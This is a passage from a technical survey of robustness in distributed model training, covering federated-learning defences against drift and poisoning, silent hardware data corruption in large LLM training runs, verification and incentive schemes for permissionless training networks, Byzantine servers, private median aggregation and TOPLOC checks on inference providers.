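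DynaBRO also needs a shorter history than worker momentum. In a run of 10,000 rounds, momentum carries information from roughly the last hundred rounds, while DynaBRO uses about a dozen on average, again ignoring constants. A worker that has recovered from a fault therefore stops sending traces of it sooner. A short history might help honest clients adapt to drift for the same reason, but Dorfman and colleagues assume that all honest workers draw from one fixed distribution, so their proof doesn't cover drift.

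Several defences track how a client behaves over time, but they interpret persistent deviation in opposite ways. The Beijing system treats a lasting rise in error as evidence of real change, whereas *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019) proposes blocking clients that keep sending updates unlike the combined model. Persistence can distinguish a lasting change from a passing fault, but a patient attacker can also deviate persistently. Under the blocking rule, the two early clients in the example would look worse with every round.

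In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026) flag clients whose loss stagnates or suddenly jumps. They tested this on handwritten digits, giving clients different data and having attackers manipulate losses. An honest client's loss could also jump, for example when a hospital starts using a new scanner. The method doesn't exclude flagged clients, which limits the harm if it flags an honest one. *GShield* (2025) learns what normal gradients look like and isolates updates that depart from them, so it could isolate honest clients' updates if their data change after it has learned the pattern.

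Agreement among clients gives the server more information. *STAR-FL* (2026) combines the similarity of clients' updates with their consistency over time to detect backdoor attacks. If at most f clients are Byzantine, any f + 1 that report the same change must include an honest one. The trimmed mean in the example also began to move at f + 1 clients. But agreement doesn't show how widespread a change is. In a mimic attack, two attackers could copy one hospital that got a new scanner early, and the server would see what looked like three hospitals with that scanner.

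Checking against correct labels is the most direct way to tell new data from false data. If an outside expert labels some of the two early clients' new cases, the server can test whether those clients' updates lower the loss on those cases. With a test set collected before the change, the server could wrongly reject the updates, as it can with FLTrust. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) considers access to any central test dataset impractical. It instead feeds random noise into each client's model and looks for unusual activity inside it. This method needs no test data, but unusual activity alone doesn't show whether the client's training data were new or false.

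Labels are also expensive, so clients have to choose which cases to have labelled. In Röder and Schleif's system, the server limits the number of labels per round, and each client decides whether to request a label for each input as it arrives. The client favours inputs whose internal representations in the current model differ from those of inputs it has already selected. This selection needs no labels and could direct experts to the first cases of a new condition. However, before using those labels as evidence against an attacker, the server would have to verify that the client had not invented the cases.

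## Hardware faults in data centres: counts and injected errors

One company usually owns all the machines in a data centre where a large model trains, so it has little reason to suspect that anyone has programmed them to send false results. Some machines still send wrong numbers, because a defective chip can miscalculate without raising an error signal (silent data corruption).

### How a chip produces a wrong number

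A chip represents a number as a row of bits and calculates with circuits that set each bit to 0 or 1. In a stuck-at fault, a defect holds one point in a circuit at 0 or at 1 whatever the input. The result is still correct when the calculation needs that value at that point, so the chip can give wrong results for some inputs and not others. Other defects slow a signal down. The chip reads a circuit's output at fixed moments, and if the signal arrives late, the chip reads the wrong value. These timing faults may appear only at certain temperatures, voltages or clock speeds. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces such defects to flaws that factory tests missed, weak parts that fail early in use, and wear.

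The size of the error depends on which bit flips. Many models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits (the mantissa). For a gradient entry of 0.01, flipping the last mantissa bit changes the value by about 0.6%, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to roughly 3.4 × 10³⁶.

Data-centre memory uses an error-correcting code to guard against some errors. The memory stores a few extra bits calculated from the data and checks them when it reads the data back. The common version of the code corrects one flipped bit and detects two. The code can't detect faulty arithmetic. If a circuit multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 7, the memory calculates the extra bits for 7, and the later check finds no error. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, add that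 these codes also miss errors on unprotected connections and can fail when three or more bits flip.

All-reduce then sends every machine the same wrong total, so every copy of the model takes the same wrong step. Because the copies remain identical, comparing them does not reveal the error. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that the summing also hides which machine caused the error.

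Averaging dilutes small errors. If one of 1,000 machines sends a gradient entry that is 5% too large, the average is off by about 0.005%. But averaging can't dilute a NaN ("not a number"), the value a chip produces for undefined results such as infinity minus infinity. Any sum that includes a NaN is a NaN, so if one machine sends a NaN, every machine gets a NaN for that entry.

### What operators have counted

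*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes processor cores at Google that had passed the factory's tests but occasionally miscalculated, usually without any other symptom. The paper calls these cores "mercurial". Most system software is designed for processors that either work correctly or stop. Mercurial cores were extremely rare, but Google's fleet was large enough that the disruption they caused became a distinct problem. Because a defect may affect only one component of a core, a small change to a program could make the same core much more or much less reliable.

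*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report on its Llama 3 model, which attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts these at 1.4% of unexpected interruptions, which implies a total of about 430. Six interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs is about one per 147,000 GPU-days, or one in about 400 years for a single GPU. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one every day and a half.

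The other figure comes from Google, which estimated that an event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Ma and colleagues cite the estimate without a number of chips, so it can't be converted into a rate per chip. Meta's six events in 54 days average one every nine days, but the similarity means little if the clusters differed in size or the companies looked for corruption in different ways.

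In a larger count published by ByteDance, Wan and colleagues recorded about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. A NaN appeared in 148 of the incidents (0.3%). The paper does not count silent corruption separately, and the NaN count is a poor substitute because bad data and programming errors also cause NaNs. Among jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, engineers traced four NaN incidents in one month, three to infrastructure and one to a user's code.

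A different count in the paper comes closer. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, 1.23% of failures remained unexplained after every simpler remedy and required a special search for faulty machines. (The paper's percentages fit a total of 163 failures, which would make that two cases.)

### Why the counts are too low

These counts include only faults that people noticed, for example because a job was interrupted or a NaN appeared. They miss errors that change the model slightly and leave the loss curve smooth. The 1.4% is therefore a share of interruptions and doesn't measure how many training steps used wrong numbers.

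Tests of the machines also miss faults. At ByteDance, the chip maker's diagnostic program caught only 70% of faulty machines. The true figure may be lower, because the operator can count a missed fault only if it eventually finds that fault some other way. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines responsible.

Machines can also develop faults after passing their tests. Ma and colleagues confirmed that some machines in their study were healthy at first and began to fail after use in training. A training run can occupy its machines for months, and the operator can't run the full tests on them until the run ends.

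### Training on faulty machines

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider's tests had flagged for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Adding numbers in a different order can change how the sum is rounded, so the researchers used a compiler that fixes the order of all operations. Healthy machines then produced results identical to the last bit, so any difference within a pair came from the fault.

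In the most detailed test, the program compared the outputs of each part of the model and replaced the faulty machine's numbers with correct ones before the next part began. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values in one type of layer were wrong. Three machines showed no errors in this test, although they had failed the provider's test. Errors tended to come in bursts, with long correct stretches between them.

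When both machines started each step from the same parameters, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradient's length.

When the researchers let the errors accumulate during training from scratch, the loss on all 15 faulty machines stayed almost identical to the loss on healthy ones, but the parameters drifted steadily away from those of the healthy machines. One machine made no error for 450 steps, and then its model drifted about as fast as the others. The speed of the drift seems to depend less on the number of errors than on training, which amplifies any small disturbance.

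Such drift does not always make a model worse. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B to answer multiple-choice questions. On most faulty machines, its accuracy was close to normal, and its answers differed from those of the healthy machine's model no more than they did when the training data was reshuffled. The loss sometimes spiked, but training usually recovered. On one machine, the spike came near the end and training did not recover. The resulting model answered 0% of one test's questions correctly, compared with 91% for the model from a healthy machine and 56% before fine-tuning. The same machine produced normal models on two other tests.

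These results come from machines whose faults a test had caught, so they may not represent the faults that tests miss. Each faulty machine also did all the work for its model, with no healthy machines to dilute its errors. On the other hand, the measurements slowed the machines down, which can make faults rarer. One machine produced errors in every step under light monitoring but very few under detailed monitoring.

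### Injecting faults on purpose

Faulty machines are scarce and fail unpredictably, so other researchers inject errors into healthy ones. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications on a single GPU as it trained models similar to LLaMA, with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. On the smallest model, they tested each of the 32 positions in a register that holds two bfloat16 numbers, injecting errors in about one in ten training steps. Flips in 22 positions had no measurable effect on the loss. Flips in four others raised the loss, and flips in the remaining six produced NaNs. All ten were exponent bits.

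The frequency of errors mattered as much as their position. In another test, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with an error in every step, 4.77 with an error in one step in ten, 4.33 with one in a hundred, and 4.30 with one in a thousand. Altenbernd and colleagues stress that real faults occur at lower rates than most of these.

They also found a weakness in gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a limit τ by multiplying it by τ divided by its length. If the calculated length is infinite, the factor is zero, and so is the clipped gradient. This can happen even if every entry is finite, because calculating the length involves squaring each entry, and the square of 10²⁰ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. In data-parallel training, one machine's error could erase the work of thousands of machines for that step, and the optimiser would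 move the model by momentum alone.

Tyagi and colleagues studied permanent chip faults, which last for the rest of the run. They simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU, recorded the error patterns that escaped the chip's own checks, and replayed these patterns while training GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters. Each of the 7,664 runs used 16 GPUs, one of them faulty. A run counted as unchanged if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 1% of normal.

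The table gives the smaller model's results in three number formats. FP16 has five exponent bits, bfloat16 has eight, and FP8 has only eight bits in total.

| Format | Unchanged | Degraded or altered | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because its surviving runs stay closest to normal. But FP8 runs also crash most often, so an operator who counts crashes would rank it as the least resilient. A crash is easy to notice, whereas an FP16 run can finish with a bad model. With a fault active in every step, the median FP16 run had a normal perplexity of 28.6, but the worst 5% had values above 192. They attribute the crashes in bfloat16 and FP8 to a narrower range of representable numbers, but this can't explain the bfloat16 crashes because bfloat16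 has a much wider range than FP16.

The shares in the table also depend on how often the researchers activated each fault. Faults active in up to 1% of steps left perplexity indistinguishable from normal in every format, and damage appeared at 5% and above.

Some runs with normal perplexity still produced models that did worse on two language tests. Ordinary variation may explain part of the drop, since reshuffling the data alone changed answers considerably in the study by Ma and colleagues.

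The two injection studies got different results for errors in the forward pass, when the model computes its predictions. Altenbernd and colleagues found that these errors rarely affected the final loss. Tyagi and colleagues found them among the most harmful, with crash rates of about 60% at some fault rates. The studies also injected different faults, with one flipping a chosen bit in an instruction's input and the other corrupting whole patches of a layer's output.

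Tung and colleagues, who include several members of the LLM-PRISM team, spent three million hours of simulation on stuck-at faults in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU. They reduced the GPU to two of its processing blocks and ran 63 small programs on it, such as additions and matrix products. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a detected error or a program that hung. Many other faults have no effect. A preliminary check found that the inputs of one typical program could not trigger 78% of the candidate faults. The study did not run a language model, so its results don't show whether these faults would degrade training or make it fail.

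Of the 600 million wrong values, 50.7% were zeros, 48.3% were other finite numbers, and 1.0% were NaN or infinite. Most of the zeros came from faults in control logic, which stopped a calculation and left the memory with its initial zeros. If a training program reuses memory, these faults might leave old numbers there instead.

This suggests that an alarm for NaNs would miss most silent corruption, though perhaps less than the 1% implies. A single fault produced 24,000 wrong values on average, and one NaN among them would trigger the alarm. Ordinary wrong numbers can also become NaNs later in the calculation.

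The study also casts doubt on experiments that flip one bit at a time. Single flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip errors. Exponent bits were the least likely to change, yet they were the only ones that mattered in the test by Altenbernd and colleagues.

### What detection and recovery cost

The most thorough defence is to perform every calculation twice and compare, but this doubles the hardware. Operators therefore combine cheaper methods.

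Operators screen machines before they join a job and after they leave one. Besides stress tests, the cloud provider in the study by Ma and colleagues runs a short language-model training run and compares the output with stored correct values. After a NaN, ByteDance has each machine load the same small model and take one training step on the same input, which must produce the same bits on every machine. Tests interrupt useful work and can have side effects. ByteDance once traced a slowdown to a diagnostic program that had removed a setting for the GPUs' clock speed.

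A fault may appear only under the exact workload of the real job, so ByteDance's last resort is to replay the job on subsets of its machines, with fewer layers but the same division of the model within each copy. For example, 24 machines numbered 0 to 23 could form six groups of four neighbours in the first replay, where the group with machines 12 to 15 produces errors. In the second replay, the machines are grouped by the remainder when their number is divided by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 produces errors. Only machine 13 is in both groups. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that its fault shows up in both replays. If two faulty machines were in different groups each time, up to four machines would be suspects.

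ByteDance took an average of 71 minutes to resolve a NaN incident, compared with 93 seconds for an ordinary GPU software error. Leaving 9,600 GPUs idle for 71 minutes would lose about 11,400 GPU-hours.

Monitoring the loss and the gradient norm adds almost no overhead. ByteDance reacts when either rises fivefold. This alarm would catch an error of 10³⁶ but not the 5.1% errors on the faulty machines that Ma and colleagues tested. Standard training software also skips a step when the loss is NaN. In the LLM-PRISM runs, this turned many crashes into brief spikes.

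Altenbernd and colleagues propose a more sensitive alarm, triggered by sudden jumps in the size of the parameter updates. When it goes off, the machine repeats the step. In 10,000-step tests, injected faults raised the loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.26. The alarm slowed training by about 1%. However, the researchers switched the fault off during the repeated step, and a permanent fault could corrupt that step too.

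Checksums can verify a matrix product without repeating it. Suppose a chip calculates

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of the left matrix add up to (4, 6). Multiplying this row by the second matrix gives (62, 72), which must equal the column sums of the result. If the chip had produced 51 instead of 50, the second column would add up to 73, which doesn't match 72. For large matrices, the extra row adds little work. But rounding makes the sums differ slightly even on a working chip, so the check needs a tolerance and can miss small errors. It also doesn't cover the nonlinear operations between matrix products. Ma and colleagues found that checksums didn't reliably detect the corruption on their machines. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that those faults were outside the matrix circuits.

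Ma and colleagues suggest recomputing a sample instead. An extra copy of the model would repeat the work of a different regular copy in each step and compare gradients. With 128 regular copies, this adds under 1% to the hardware. A fault that occurs in every step would be detected within 128 steps, but one that occurs in one step out of 1,000 would take about 128,000 steps to detect on average, which may be longer than the whole run.

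After finding the fault, the operator replaces the machine and restarts training from a checkpoint, a saved state of the run. Saving used to be so slow that operators did it only about every half hour. On 16,384 GPUs, a common method paused training for 13 seconds per save, while ByteDance's system, which copies the state to other machines' memory in the background, paused it for only 0.02 seconds. ByteDance's system can save after every step and slows training by less than 1%. Frequent saves help most with crashes. If a silent error goes unnoticed for a week, every checkpoint from that week contains it, and the operator needs an older one.

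With these measures, ByteDance kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive up to 97% of the time. A 3% loss is equivalent to leaving 288 of those GPUs idle for the whole job.

### Would robust aggregation help?

A robust aggregation rule that tolerates arbitrary updates should in principle tolerate updates from a broken chip, but none of the fault experiments above tested this. Ma and colleagues trained on one machine at a time, Altenbernd and colleagues trained on one GPU, and the LLM-PRISM runs used plain averaging.

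One obstacle is that no single machine computes a whole update for a large model. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices among several GPUs, and pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different GPUs. One ByteDance test used 128 copies of a 256-billion-parameter model, each divided among 128 GPUs. A robust rule would then have only 128 updates to compare from 16,384 GPUs, and each update would be in 128 slices.

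Both the coordinate-wise median and Krum can be computed when updates are split into slices. The median needs only the 128 versions of each number, so the GPUs that hold the same slice can compute it together. If each GPU handles 1/128 of the slice, it receives 128 versions of a piece 1/128 as long, and the total traffic is about the same as in a ring all-reduce. Krum needs distances between whole updates, but the squared distances can be computed separately for each slice and then summed.

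More seriously, one faulty GPU can spoil the work of 127 others. A wrong number in the forward pass spreads to the GPUs that share the layer and to later layers, so the error can reach every slice of that copy's update. Sixteen faulty GPUs are only one in a thousand, but if each belongs to a different copy, they spoil 16 of 128 updates, or 12.5%. A robust rule that drops those updates also discards the correct work of about 2,000 healthy GPUs.

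Robust rules are also poorly suited to small errors. If one update is off by 5.1% of its length, the plain average of 128 updates is off by about 0.04%. Mini-batch noise probably makes healthy updates differ by more than 5%, so a robust rule could not pick out the faulty one and might add a larger error. In the LLM-PRISM runs, faults that struck only parameter gradients did little harm under plain averaging, which Tyagi and colleagues attribute to momentum and the averaging over GPUs. Errors from the forward pass did far more damage even though they reach the other copies through the same average, so it probably also matters that a parameter-gradient error stays in one layer.

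A robust rule would help against very large errors, because it would stop them before they enter the sum. Bounding the norm of each copy's update does the same with less computation, provided that it also rejects NaNs. Ordinary clipping acts too late, because it is applied to the combined gradient.

No aggregation rule can correct an error that happens after aggregation. The proofs assume a reliable server, but in a data centre the chips that combine the updates are the same kind as those that compute them. Many training systems also save memory by having each GPU store the optimiser's data for only some of the parameters. That GPU then calculates the new values of those parameters for every copy of the model, so there is no second result to compare with its own.

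Unlike a federated server, a data-centre operator can also run the same batch on other machines and compare the results bit by bit if one copy's update looks suspicious.

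## Training runs open to untrusted machines

The owner of a data centre can take a suspect machine out of service and repeat its work on another. Some developers instead train models on computers that strangers connect over the internet. They call such a run permissionless if people can join without personal approval.

Robust aggregation assumes that at most f of n workers are Byzantine, but an open run may have nothing to enforce this limit. If one person can register any number of workers, an attacker facing 20 honest workers can register 21 and outvote them, which is called a Sybil attack. Banning a worker blocks only that name, so the attacker can return under another.

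Many open runs also pay their participants, which adds a motive missing from the simulated attacks. Most cheaters would rather be paid for work they have not done than ruin the model. A participant who copies someone else's update may do little harm to the model, but the network pays twice for the same work. Developers therefore often check the work itself instead of relying only on a robust average.

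### Repeating the work

The most direct check is replication with voting, the classical remedy for Byzantine faults. DRACO, which Chen, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies it to gradients. In its simplest version, the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1, has every member of a group compute the gradient for the same batch, and accepts the majority's answer.

With 15 workers and f = 2, the server forms three groups of five and recovers three correct gradients. Their average is exactly what honest workers would have produced, so Byzantine workers cause no error floor. However, 15 workers do the work of three, and the workers in each group must share their data.

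Rechecking a random sample takes less computation. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues have each worker draw its batch from a public random seed and publish a hash of its gradient, a short code that commits the worker to its answer. A joint lottery then picks a few workers to recompute the gradients of a few others. If two results differ, the remaining workers repeat the calculation and ban whichever worker was wrong, which may be the one that did the check. Because the lottery comes after the hashes, a cheating worker can't know in advance which gradients will be checked.

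If checkers repeat each task with probability p, independently of the others, a worker that fakes k tasks escapes detection with probability

$$(1-p)^k .$$

If each task has a 1% chance of being checked, a worker has a 90% chance of submitting 10 fake results without being caught, a 37% chance of submitting 100, and a less than 1% chance of submitting 500. On average, it is caught on its hundredth fake. A worker that fakes only every tenth task lasts for ten times as many tasks, because checks on its honest tasks find nothing wrong.

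Whether this deters cheating depends on what a cheat loses. Suppose a task pays \$1 and costs an honest worker \$0.80 in electricity and hardware, which leaves a profit of \$0.20. Faking the task costs nothing and pays \$1 with probability 99%. If a banned worker can return at once under a new name, cheating remains more profitable until the operator rechecks over 80% of all tasks. Alternatively, the operator can keep p at 1% and require a deposit that a caught cheat forfeits. The deposit D must satisfy

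$$0.99 - 0.01\,D < 0.20, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D > 79.$$

A worker would thus have to put down roughly the pay for 80 tasks before starting.

Deposits and spot checks work less well against sabotage. Someone who wants to damage the model may need only one harmful update, which escapes spot checks of 1% of updates 99% of the time. If the saboteur sends one under each of 50 names, the chance that all 50 escape is still 61%. When a check catches one, the update may already be in the model. The operator therefore also has to limit how much a single update can change the model.

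### Paying for a lower loss

Checking work by recomputing it holds participants to one prescribed calculation. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, object that participants may depart from that calculation in useful ways, for example by training on more data than required. Their system, Gauntlet, instead scores an update by its effect on the model.

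A participant is called a peer, and a machine called the validator does the scoring. For an update Δ, current parameters θ and a data sample D, the score is

$$S(\Delta, D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D),$$

where L is the loss and β a step size below the normal one. A good update lowers the loss and has a positive score. Scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the peers it tests in the same round, and it keeps a running rating for each peer, much as chess federations do for players.

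A copied update would get a good score too. To catch copying, the validator assigns each peer its own data every round and scores the update on both the assigned data and a random sample. Suppose an honest peer's update lowers the loss by 0.005 on its assigned data and by 0.002 on random data. The difference is positive because the peer trained on the assigned data. A copier's update lowers the loss by about 0.002 on both, so the difference is positive about half the time and negative otherwise. The validator keeps a running average μ of the sign of this difference, which stays well above zero for the honest peer and near zero for the copier. The validator then multiplies μ by the peer's rating to get the final score.

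The test uses only the sign of the difference. A peer that copies an update and adds a little training on its own data might therefore pass the test while doing only a fraction of the normal work.

Checks that need less computation cover more peers. Each peer uploads two parameter values from every tensor of its model, and the validator uses them to estimate how many steps out of date the peer's copy is. A peer that is more than three steps off, uploads late or uses the wrong format has its μ multiplied by 0.75, so five such failures reduce μ to less than a quarter of its original value.

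The payment formula discourages people from splitting their hardware among many names. The system subtracts the lowest score from each peer's score and squares the result before dividing the reward. If ten GPUs behind one name score 10 above the lowest, their weight is 100. If the same GPUs are split among ten names that each score 1 above the lowest, their total weight is 10. This works only to the extent that scores rise with computing power, and it doesn't stop an attacker who isn't interested in the money.

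Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two remaining risks. The first is that the loss may not reveal some malicious behaviour; a backdoor would be an example. The second is that a peer may send one very bad update before its score falls. To limit the damage from such an update, the system scales every update to the same length before averaging. It then keeps only the sign of each entry in the combined update, so no parameter can move by more than one fixed step per round.

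### Three open runs

Developers have described several large training runs of this kind in technical reports, and the table compares three of them. A token is a word or part of a word.

| | Templar-1B | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.2 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Participation | 15 updates per round | 16.9 updates per round on average | 330 contributors' machines over 40 days |
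| Admission | open to anyone | open, but peers need at least eight B200 GPUs | hardware, network and software checks |
| Main check | Gauntlet | Gauntlet | software check on entry |
| Who controls aggregation | validator picks the updates | validator picks the updates | company's own machines average the parameters |

Templar-1B was the first test of Gauntlet at this scale. In each of 20,000 rounds, the validators tested five peers and combined the updates of the 15 peers with the highest scores. The finished model did about as well as one that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The open run's loss fell faster in the first half, which the researchers take as a sign that peers trained on extra data to earn more.

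They say that scaling the updates "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers" but give no figures. They simulated the scoring system with a peer that had twice the usual data and a peer that had fallen three steps behind, but not with a deliberate attacker.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) scaled this system up. Each peer takes 30 training steps, compresses its update more than 146-fold and uploads it to cloud storage. The validator selects at most 20 updates per round, and every peer downloads them and computes the average itself. Updates are scaled relative to their median length, so an unusually long one can't dominate the average.

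On average, 24.4 peers submitted an update each round, and 16.9 of these updates entered the model. The operators deliberately keep a few peers in reserve to replace those that drop out, so the difference of 7.5 is not a count of cheats. The report mentions rejecting low-quality updates and suspected copies but doesn't give their number, and it describes no deliberate attack on the run. Its results therefore show that the system could train a large model with the peers that took part, but not how many dishonest peers it could withstand.

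The number of independent participants is also uncertain. Lidin and colleagues count at least 70 registered identities and call this a lower bound on the number of participants, since an identity can change hands. But one person can hold several identities, so the true number could be below 70.

Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of open participation. LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and a model with similar scores is far behind the best current models.

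### Admission checks in the Pluralis run

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the third run, in which no contributor held the whole model. The company Pluralis Research split the model's layers into seven stages, and each contributor's machine held one stage. Data passed through one machine per stage, and machines with the same stage regularly averaged their parameters. Contributors could host only the middle stages. The company ran the first and last stages and all the machines that computed averages.

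"Permissionless" here means anyone could apply. An admission server could check memory, connection speed and whether the applicant was running an unmodified copy of the software. It admitted machines gradually and gave each a short-lived signed credential. The operator could expel a machine by refusing to renew its credential. Every machine belonged to a registered account, so the operator could also bar all the machines under an account.

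These measures had to work despite constant turnover, since contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. In tests, Avraham and colleagues shut down up to five contributors' machines in the middle of an averaging round. Over 90% of the data still arrived, and the following rounds were normal. In other tests, shutting down four of the company's own machines caused only a brief disturbance. These were all crash faults, so they don't show what would happen if a machine sent false numbers.

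False numbers would be a serious problem because the published averaging algorithm is a weighted mean. Each machine's weight is the number of training examples it reports having processed since the last round. If 19 machines report 100 examples each and a twentieth falsely reports 1.9 million, the twentieth has 99.9% of the weight. The main protection is the check that the software is unmodified, which works only if someone with full control of a machine can't fool it.

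The division into stages creates another vulnerability. As with a faulty GPU in a data centre, false results from an early stage corrupt the gradients of honest machines in later stages, so a robust average within a later stage might not help.

Avraham and colleagues say that the model's training loss stayed close to that of a conventional run, and that the system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a data centre with H100 GPUs. In tests on a smaller model, training went worse when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in averaging.

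### When the server may lie too

All three runs still rely on the honesty of a central participant. In Templar-1B, the validator with the largest stake (a deposit it can lose for misconduct) published the list of the 15 selected peers. A dishonest validator could have put its associates on that list.

One remedy is to run several copies of the server. As before, voting on outputs takes 2f + 1 copies, and agreement on unsigned inputs takes 3f + 1. But model updates are large, and agreeing on each one takes several rounds of messages. GuanYu avoids formal agreement by having each worker collect models from a majority of the servers and take their median. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) presents LiuBei, a later system that reduces message traffic further.

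In LiuBei, a worker downloads the model from one server at a time and applies two tests. It knows its own last gradient, so it can predict roughly where an honest server would have moved the model, and it rejects a model too far from that prediction. It also computes the ratio

$$k = \frac{\|g_{t+1} - g_t\|}{\|\hat\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\|},$$

where $g_t$ and $g_{t+1}$ are its gradients at the old and the downloaded model, θ is the old model and $\hat\theta$ its prediction. An unusually large k means that the gradient has changed more than a normal step would explain. If either test fails, the worker tries the next server. Every so often, all servers exchange their models and combine them with a robust rule, so that honest copies don't drift apart.

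With four servers, one of them Byzantine, the limit for k is the 75th percentile of earlier ratios. If honest ratios keep the same distribution, about a quarter of honest models will fail this check too, and the worker has to download another. LiuBei needs at least 3f + 1 servers to tolerate f Byzantine ones. In its designers' tests, it lost about 5% accuracy and took about 24% longer than ordinary training, but processed 70% more data per second than GuanYu. It assumes that all messages arrive within a known time and that workers draw data from the same distribution.

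Machines can also train without servers. In gossip training, each machine averages its model with those of a few neighbours, so information spreads through the network. A robust rule then needs an honest majority in every neighbourhood, not just in the network as a whole. Suppose 10% of 10,000 machines are Byzantine and each machine has five random neighbours. About 0.9% of the honest machines, or about 77, will have three or more Byzantine neighbours. These machines lack an honest majority even when their own models are counted, and they can then pass bad models on to others.

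Gossip also makes checking harder. Lidin and colleagues tried an early version of Gauntlet in which models could partly diverge. They often couldn't tell whether a poor score came from a poor update or from a difference between the peer's model and the validator's.

### Combining updates that nobody may see

Machines without a trusted server also have to show their updates to one another, and an update can reveal a lot about the data used to compute it. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compute an approximate coordinate-wise median without revealing any single value.

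The protocol finds the median by counting how many values are at or below a series of thresholds. For each threshold, each party answers only yes or no. Suppose nine parties hold the values 1 to 9, and the median must lie between 0 and 16. Eight values are at most 8, which is a majority of the nine, so the median is at most 8. Only four are at most 4, so the median is above 4. Six are at most 6, and five are at most 5, so the median is above 4 and at most 5.

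This also limits each liar to changing a count by at most one, because the protocol rejects any answer other than 0 or 1. Two liars among the nine could only move the result to somewhere between 3 and 7.

Small committees add up the answers using secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing unless enough members combine them. The committees form a tree, and each passes its subtotal upwards. Touat and colleagues tested the protocol with up to a million participants and report that the busiest participant sends nearly a thousand times less data than in the closest earlier system.

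Before revealing a count, the committees add random noise so that nobody can infer one party's answer from the total. This is differential privacy. With 20 questions and a privacy allowance ρ of 0.1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{20}{2\times 0.1}} = 10.$$

This much noise is negligible among a million phones but would swamp the answers of 20 hospitals. The noise is larger in practice because the allowance has to cover all of a model's many parameters.

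The security proof requires that fewer than a quarter of the parties be Byzantine and that the attacker choose them before the protocol starts. This limit is lower than the median's usual limit of one half because more than two thirds of each committee must be honest. If 20% of all parties are Byzantine, a random committee of 30 has about a 6% chance of containing ten or more Byzantine parties, so committees must be large enough to make this rare. Touat and colleagues also assume that every party has a verified identity, so the protocol needs a separate defense against Sybil attacks. It also has the same problems as the median when parties' data differ.

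### Checking answers from strangers' machines

Networks of strangers also run trained models and sell the answers. A provider can save money by secretly using a smaller model or lower numerical precision. A general cryptographic proof of the computation would rule this out, but producing one is still very slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) cites a system that needs 986 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 23 days for a 2,000-token answer.

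TOPLOC checks a provider's work using a small fingerprint of the model's internal numbers. While generating an answer, the provider records the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer once every 32 tokens. TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding differences between machines affect them least. A checker later runs the same model on the finished text and compares its own values with the recorded ones. This is much faster than generating the answer because the checker can process all tokens at once.

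The fingerprint is a polynomial through the recorded points. Suppose the two largest values are 5 at position 1 and 3 at position 2. The line P(x) = 7 − 2x passes through both, so the provider sends only the coefficients 7 and −2. The checker finds its own two largest values and computes P at their positions. If it also has 5 at position 1 and 3 at position 2, the results match. If a different model has its largest values elsewhere, P gives unrelated numbers there. In the real system, 128 coefficients and one extra number take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the full hidden layer would take.

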